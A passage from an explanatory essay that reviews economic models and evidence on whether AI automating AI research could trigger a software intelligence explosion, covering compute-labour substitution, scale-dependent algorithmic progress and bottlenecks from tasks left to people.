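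When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so every doubling of labour raises research effort by the same percentage, and effort can grow without limit.

In a simple example, labour and compute have equal weights, both start at 1, and ρ is −0.4. If labour grows thirtyfold while compute stays at 1, L^ρ falls to about 0.26. The average of 1 and 0.26 is 0.63, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 3.2. Thirty times the labour therefore yields only about three times the research effort. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and research effort approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times its starting level.

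The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with equal weights and compute fixed.

| σ | ρ | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

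Small differences in σ have little effect when labour grows thirtyfold, but a large effect when it grows a millionfold. Full automation could multiply labour about a thousandfold in one step, if a company with thousands of researchers can run AI equivalent to millions.

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly its share of research spending, the ceiling is 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. With a weight of 0.6, the ceilings are 9.9 and 98. Duplicated work lowers them, because the pace of progress depends on R^λ. At λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research effort makes progress only 8 times as fast. The ceiling is proportional to compute, so a laboratory could double it by doubling the chips it uses for experiments.

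Acceleration would end well before research effort reached its ceiling. With equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort at first, so r has to be above 2 for progress to speed up. As labour becomes abundant, each extra 1% adds less. At ρ = −0.4, this threshold rises to 3.5 once labour has grown tenfold, and to 17 once it has grown a thousandfold. Even at ρ = −0.2, the threshold after a thousandfold rise is 5, above nearly all published estimates of r. A laboratory in this position would get a one-off speed-up of perhaps five or ten times when AI took over the research, and progress would then slow down.

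### One dataset, two answers

Past spending by AI companies is some evidence about σ, because computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have shifted their budgets towards chips if computation and researchers are substitutes, and towards researchers if they are complements, since cheap chips are of little use without enough people to run experiments on them.

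Whitfill and Wu tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, or 27 firm-years in all. They estimated the equation

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. They took headcounts from a business database and compute prices from the rental rates of chips. Some wages came from company accounts, and they worked out the others from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

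When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as a raw quantity of calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments whose size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are strict complements, so adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

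A simplified example shows how the same data can produce both answers. Suppose that computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff expands both its training runs and its research compute a thousandfold. If we measure research compute in calculations, its use rose a thousandfold as its price fell tenfold, so σ is 3. But an experiment that keeps pace with training runs is now a thousand times larger, so it costs a hundred times more even at the lower price per calculation. The company still runs as many of these experiments as before, as if nothing could replace them, so σ is 0.

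The conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware are very different in the two cases:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 divided by the weight of labour.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because then even a human staff of constant size could set off an explosion. So if σ is below 1 and experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, software alone almost certainly can't sustain acceleration, though it could still produce a temporary burst.

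They repeated both estimates in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| 2024 left out | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
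| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but in the last row, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. The evidence for substitution is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests. If compute prices fell faster than rental rates show, perhaps because better algorithms got more out of each chip, the same purchases would imply a lower σ. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

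It is hard to choose between the two measures. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw compute is the right measure. Much of the variation in the data also comes from companies expanding their training runs over time. They may have done so because larger models performed better or because investors offered more money, and neither would be evidence that chips can replace researchers.

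### How laboratories divide their compute

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Companies rarely disclose it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year.

This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. The estimate of σ then depends on how headcount changed as prices changed, and uses no direct evidence of how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio varied much over time.

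If research compute in the simplified example had grown a hundredfold while training runs grew a thousandfold, the same calculation would give a σ of 2 for raw compute and 0.5 for near-frontier experiments. The inputs would still be substitutes on the first measure but not on the second, though labour could partly replace experiments on both.

The one-third figure comes from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years, and actual research spending in 2024 may have been about $2 billion. Much of the "training" money probably also went to experiments, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

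OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, instead of one third as much. If all of that other compute had gone to experiments that each used 1% as much compute as a final run, OpenAI could have run about 900 of them for each final run.

The ratio was about 3.4 at MiniMax and 7 at Z.ai, the two smaller companies that Denain and Wu studied. They expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since those companies can copy methods that others have already tested. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, and without one group of video models its ratio would also be about 7. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented language models.

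The ratio affects the estimates of σ only through its changes from year to year, and the available figures are snapshots that don't show those changes. Replacing one third with nine would not change the estimates if the ratio had stayed at nine throughout. A permanent difference between companies would not change them either, because Whitfill and Wu allow each company its own baseline. The ratio has clearly moved since the data ended. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the company's total compute was growing quickly.

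The large share of spending that goes to experiments shows that companies currently find them valuable, but not that they are irreplaceable. Spending shares are evidence about the weight α, while σ determines how that weight would change if labour became a thousand times more abundant.

### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Because there is so little direct evidence, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* turns to other industries. It cites an estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that σ between labour and capital is 0.7 in American manufacturing. Capital here means equipment and buildings, which stand in for compute. Epoch AI concludes that a σ this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

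The threshold calculation supports that conclusion. With equal weights, ρ = −0.4 and r = 3, progress would stop accelerating once efficiency had risen 5.7-fold. Epoch AI also observes that AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress of the software fields it has studied. But Epoch AI regards all this evidence as poor and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research.

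Forethought accepts the formula for the sake of argument but doubts that estimates from factories apply. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. These studies typically cover about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. That is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but the true ceiling could be lower or higher.

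A second reply is that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but over the years it can adopt methods that suit more workers. Charles Jones suggested this in 2003 to explain why σ seems close to 1 over long periods. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI could reorganize research in days or weeks. That speed is plausible, but the argument also requires the existence of good research methods that use much more thought and much less computation.

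Forethought's extreme example is that enough AI researchers could replace compute entirely by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, though it says this isn't feasible in practice. AI researchers also run on chips, so they would use far more computation this way than they saved.

Manufacturing studies count workers but don't allow for them becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was six times. If that is right, existing human talent would be enough to exceed the ceiling of 5.7 times that follows from ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it would be a strange coincidence if the ceiling were so close to present human ability.

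Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Better researchers could choose more promising ideas, design more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early. A washing machine factory has few such ways to get by with less equipment. Progress could also come through whichever route needs the least compute, such as building better tools around an existing model. Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

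The history of computing is evidence against a low σ for raw compute. The formula is symmetric, so if scarce chips limit the value of extra labour, scarce labour should also limit the value of extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold per decade. The research workforce has grown far less. At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold rise in compute relative to labour should have reduced compute's share of research spending from half to about 6%. Yet compute accounts for most research spending at leading companies.

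Someone who thinks more researchers are a poor substitute for experiments can avoid this conclusion by counting near-frontier experiments instead of calculations. The number of these experiments has grown far less than a millionfold, because each one requires more calculations as models get larger.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Suppose first that they do not. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, an experiment on a model of a given capability needs half as much computation, so a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the production function have doubled, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The ceiling disappears, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, even if compute and labour are as hard to substitute for each other as capital and labour are in manufacturing.

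Now suppose that only near-frontier experiments are informative. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips, but each near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of its compute, say 1%. The number of useful experiments stays fixed, so the ceiling applies.

The answer may lie between these cases, because researchers can often predict the results of a large run from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor x. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000, and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant x does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep raising x by learning from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest models.

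Forethought argues that more researchers could make up for a fixed supply of experiments, and its main evidence is historical. Over the past decade, it says, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. If such experiments had been the main limit on progress, algorithms should have improved more and more slowly, but Forethought sees no sign that they did.

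This is strong evidence against strict complements, because if σ were zero, fewer experiments would have meant proportionally less research effort. It is much weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5, because labs were hiring quickly at the time, which could have offset part of the loss, and existing measures of algorithmic progress are too rough to reveal a moderate slowdown. The argument also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio of research compute to training compute. If near-frontier experiments did become scarcer at the leading companies, the true σ for them is probably higher than −0.10.

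However, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help most in large models tend to take the most computation to discover and confirm. A laboratory that relied on small experiments might therefore find plenty of improvements but miss the most valuable ones.

Chan and colleagues consider the question open. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods, but that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive partly for the same reason.

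Forethought very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, after allowing for limits on compute. It defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. A one-off speed-up could meet that definition if it were large enough and faded slowly.

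## Do better algorithms still help if training runs stop growing?

Software progress could be held back by a shortage of chips for training runs as well as for experiments. On fixed hardware, a laboratory would eventually have to stop enlarging its training runs, and some algorithmic advances help only in large runs. AI researchers might then make discoveries that do little to improve the next model until the laboratory gets more chips.

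Most models of the software loop leave this out. They assume that capability depends on effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. Better algorithms help as long as A is below T, and beyond that point they add nothing until T grows. The units in this example are arbitrary:

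| | A | T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithm ten times better | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Training run ten times larger | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the extreme model, the better algorithm adds no capability on its own, but it multiplies capability by ten once the training run is ten times larger. With T fixed at 100, capability can never exceed 10,000. The elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency has then fallen to zero, so the feedback loop that depends on more capable AI stops, however high r is. The laboratory could still gain AI researchers by reducing the compute needed to run its trained models.

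The extreme model also shows how the historical record could mislead researchers. They can't observe A directly, so they usually divide capability by training compute and treat the result as algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory already has the better algorithm and only enlarges its training runs from 100 to 1,000 units of compute. Capability divided by compute also rises from 100 to 1,000, which looks like a tenfold algorithmic advance even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

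### Which past advances depended on scale?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the 2025 paper tried to trace that gain to particular innovations.

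They began with a very small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well.

| Innovation | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the step that transforms each artificial neuron's signal) | 1.17-fold |
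| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | 1.67-fold |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05-fold |

These gains are modest, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes made after 2017 would give a total efficiency gain of about 3.6 times, but a model with all the changes was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none.

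The team then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced from 2017 onwards. The Transformer improved faster as training runs grew, and on the fitted curves its advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs, and the curves imply about 77 times at the scale of 2017. Even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, which the team took as typical of notable models in 2023.

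The benefit of one other change depended on scale. An influential recipe from 2020 was to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should instead increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two recipes perform similarly at the scales tested in 2020, so the newer one brings almost no benefit until training runs grow, which is close to the extreme model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale, assuming that developers had been following the older recipe, which is uncertain for many models.

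Together with a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, these two changes produce a total gain of about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year, for models whose training runs kept growing. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. For training runs fixed at 10^16 calculations, the gain over the same eleven years is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

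The choice of baseline can even determine whether we measure any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a slightly simpler Transformer.

The experiments show that some advances depend on scale, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in computation. Even if the LSTM and Transformer curves still matched the experimental results at small scale, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between their slopes were 25% smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. The experiments also leave out better data, the later stages of training and everything discovered after 2023.

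Some of the omissions could make scale more important. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which that gain grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 calculations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Forethought also suspects, but found no conclusive evidence, that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes.

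### What if compute grows more slowly?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a hardware slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the evaluation group METR, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

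Their model keeps the usual A × T, so it includes no scale-dependent algorithms. Hardware matters for a different reason, which is that algorithms improve only through experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow at the same steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as compute, which gives:

growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

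Here s is the elasticity of time horizon to training compute. In the bracket, 1 represents larger training runs and r represents better software. If r is about 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, software accounts for just under half of the growth in time horizons.

The team estimated s by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. They found that s was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Combined with the historical trend, this estimate implies that software improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

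In this model, software progress depends on experiments, which need compute, so it slows when compute growth slows. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Adding human researchers to the equation changes this only slightly, with the growth rate of time horizons falling by 45% instead of 50%.

The team applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. These dates assume that the 2019–2025 trend would otherwise continue. The delays could be longer, because there are hints in the Llama and Qwen data that returns to training compute diminish. Allowing for this raises the delay for a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

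This forecast is not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because it comes from a model in which only experiment compute improves algorithms, and that assumption rules out such an explosion from the start. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model holds only until such an explosion begins.

### Would AI researchers find the same kinds of advances?

Forethought uses an earlier version of the Gundlach results to show how much algorithms still improve when training runs do not grow. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months for frontier models, whose training runs kept growing, but only every 13 months for models trained with a fixed 10^18 calculations. Using the 13-month doubling time instead of the usual threefold yearly gain would lower the estimate of r based on language-model papers from 1.9 to about 1.1. Even 1.1 may be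 too high, because nearly all of the progress at the fixed training size came from the Transformer.

But a laboratory on fixed hardware would be training models with far more than 10^18 calculations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that when progress depends on scale, the gain on a fixed budget may be much larger if the budget is large. If the curves for the LSTM and the Transformer held all the way to 10^26, switching from the first to the second at that scale would make training several thousand times more efficient with no new chips. That stretches an already long extrapolation, but it shows that an advance that depends on scale can still immediately help a laboratory that already does large training runs. Fixed hardware would instead be an obstacle to ideas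 that need larger runs than it can support.

Training runs can also grow somewhat on fixed hardware. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a company in that position could make one run up to ten times larger by pausing experiments. It could do this only once, and during the pause it would lack the experiments it needs to find better algorithms.

Past researchers may also have found advances that depend on scale because those were the ones worth looking for. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a method that needed a run five times larger would become useful within about a year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers confined to fixed compute might look instead for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift in research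 in response to scarcity "directed technical change". The past record therefore can't show that AI researchers on fixed hardware would find only advances that require more hardware.

Past progress is also weak evidence that researchers would find enough improvements that work without larger training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed 10^19 calculations, better designs made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. Changing both together improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, roughly half the usual estimate of threefold. A determined search for small-scale gains might have done better, since developers created many of these designs to make larger training runs possible.

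The large contribution from data is more promising for the software loop, because AI researchers could improve datasets by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text. The benefit of better data could therefore also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction, with small models gaining the most.

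Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on software progress, thinks the evidence that software progress is faster than threefold a year makes an explosion more likely, while the evidence that it depends on growing training runs makes one less likely. The two effects overlap, because the faster rate also comes from years when training runs were mostly growing.

Ho thinks researchers could get around the limit by finding algorithms that improve very steeply with scale, or a great many that help at any scale. Ho expects both to be hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but can't rule out that a vast workforce of brilliant AI researchers would succeed. Better training data and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might also get around the limit. The evidence made Ho think a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, though still possible.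 Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%.

Forethought adds that dependence on scale makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower than the past suggests. If larger runs make new kinds of algorithms useful, the number found at one scale may be a poor guide to how many can be found at the next. A software loop that starts when the largest training runs use 10^32 calculations could use advances that would be useless at 10^27, so its chances may depend on how much hardware the world has built by then.

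## Does AI have to do all of the research first?

The rule that progress accelerates when r is above 1 comes from a model in which AI already does all of the research. Until AI reaches that point, the tasks left to people can limit how fast research moves, even if they are a small part of the total.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and a person spends 10 of them deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes about 11. However fast the AI is, the person still needs 10 days, so the project can't go more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

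Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, studied the same problem in whole economies. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower ones, such as many services, grows. Economic growth then depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

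The three economists applied this idea by treating research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so that doing more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If AI takes over a fixed share of the tasks, research gets a one-off boost, and after that the people doing the remaining tasks limit its growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". They simulated an American economy in which every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth explodes only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. That date depends on factories, farms and offices as well as research, so it is a poor guide to AI laboratories, but the same mechanism could apply to them.

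The limit rises if AI keeps taking over more tasks. If 1,000 researchers are split evenly across ten equally large tasks, each task has 100 people. Once AI does nine of the tasks, all 1,000 can work on the tenth, and if AI then takes over half of that task, they can all work on the other half. Aghion and colleagues show that when AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the number of people per task grows exponentially, even with no new hires. Whether people hold back progress therefore depends on how quickly their share of the work shrinks.

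### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli turned this into a test for a software intelligence explosion. The model separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks, so with a fixed stock of chips, it determines the size of the AI workforce. If an AI gets better at a task it can already do, the model counts that as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

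The table gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could achieve alone. It uses the model's formula with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 9 times the human staff | AI workforce 90 times the staff | Unlimited AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 91 | 10,000 |

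In the top row, a larger AI workforce adds almost nothing because people still have to do half of the tasks. In the first column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing either. A laboratory with 1,000 people and the equivalent of 9,000 AI researchers has 10,000 researchers, and automating more tasks only spreads the same AI workforce across more of them.

For progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware and with a fixed staff, both kinds of improvement must be fast enough:

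efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ measures how well research divides among people working at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ% (mu). If η is 1, the first condition is the familiar λ/β > 1.

The second condition concerns the ceiling in the table's last column, which is the most research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour. If σ is 0, halving the human-only share doubles that ceiling. If σ is 0.5, halving the share quadruples the ceiling, because plentiful AI work on other tasks can partly make up for scarce human work. This is why the formula divides by 1 − σ. If σ is 1 or more, human tasks no longer impose a ceiling and only the efficiency condition matters.

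Progress speeds up in the long run only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the AI workforce and the ceiling, so the lower of the two returns determines whether it does. If efficiency returns are 0.8, progress eventually slows down, whether capability returns are 3 or 10.

### From time horizons to automated work

No complete public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the rate of automation from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. If we also know how researchers divide their working hours between short and long tasks, we can calculate how much more of their work AI automates as the horizon grows.

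The spread comes from 96 tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total working time. Beyond four hours, a fitted Pareto curve roughly describes how this share shrinks, falling by about 60% each time the task length doubles. If a model's horizon is four hours, people must still do 74% of the work. At 8 hours they would do about 30%, at 16 hours 12%, and at 32 hours 5%.

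Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, using an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Software progress alone would then lengthen horizons about 2.4-fold a year and cut the human-only share of the work by roughly 69% a year. If σ is 0.61, its central value, the ceiling on research effort rises about twentyfold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ceiling doubled about three and a half times for each doubling of staff.

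To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how quickly the compute AI needs for a given task is falling, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running openly available models. The result is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the growth in staff.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
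| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each drawing the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. As Tadepalli stresses, this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. Most of that evidence is noisy, and all of it comes from a time when people did most of the research.

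The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The simulated median is only 2.01, because the plausible ranges extend further below the central values than above them. Only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the curve is a guess for work that takes a researcher weeks. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks, and a model succeeds only half of the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

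Even so, the capability condition still holds when only one of the two assumptions is pessimistic. Capability returns would be about 1.4 either with σ at 0 or with the slower rate of automation and the central σ. They drop to about 0.5 only if σ is 0 and automation is slower.

Efficiency has almost no such margin, and its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Using only the estimate from model prices would raise efficiency returns to about 1.4. Treating experiment compute as part of past research effort would lower them to 0.8. One of the four estimates counts only the algorithmic gains that do not depend on larger training runs, and using it alone would give about 0.1. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

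The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for training or experiments, so a laboratory could meet both conditions and still stall because it had too few chips to test its ideas. Other omissions could make the model too pessimistic. It never allows full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely a more efficient worker.

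### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a different reason why research by AI might speed up and then stall. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. AI agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task on their own, are cheap and fast pickers, but they can reach only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is:

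h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

Here x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and q are how quickly each finds apples. Only the first term contains y, so spending on agents never affects the upper branches.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and pick ten times faster than people for the same money, and that each $1 million spent on people halves the number of apples left. Spending $1 million on agents leaves 40% of the apples on the tree, compared with 50% for people. Spending a second $1 million the same way still leaves 40% with agents, but 25% with people. The cheapest plan is to spend about $400,000 on agents and then switch to people. The agents provide a one-off jump, after which people progress at the same rate as before, halving what remains with every further $1 million.

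This differs from the idea equation, in which a single number, A, describes the state of the technology and more AI researchers always help. In the apple model, progress depends on which improvements are left. An agent may do as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice won't produce two weeks' worth of progress, because the first run has already made the easy improvements.

The evidence for this pattern is suggestive. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, people had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the improvements made with AI saved about 1% each,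 while a new training method invented by people saved 21%. These examples date from early 2026 or before, and stronger AI models have come out since, so the examples illustrate the pattern better than they show what agents can now find.

Each new generation of agents can reach higher, which would produce a series of jumps. Cunningham and Shetty also consider agents that work on AI itself, so that the apples they pick make the next generation taller. For that loop to sustain itself, apples must be dense enough just above the agents' current reach that each extra centimetre of height yields enough new apples to add more than a centimetre to the next generation. A sparse stretch of the tree would stop the loop until people had picked enough of the higher apples to restart it. Nobody knows how many modest improvements remain undiscovered, and Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of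 concept.

The "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect follow a similar pattern. In the earlier example, two training stages use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Successive doublings of that stage's efficiency raise overall efficiency by 33%, 20%, 11% and 6%. The spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the other stage as well. AI will probably help most where checking a change takes little compute, such as when engineers make a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more, so that stage may hold up the rest.

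### More agents, more friction

Nathan Lambert (2026), who trains language models, expects a smoother slowdown in *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but thinks friction will make progress closer to linear than exponential.

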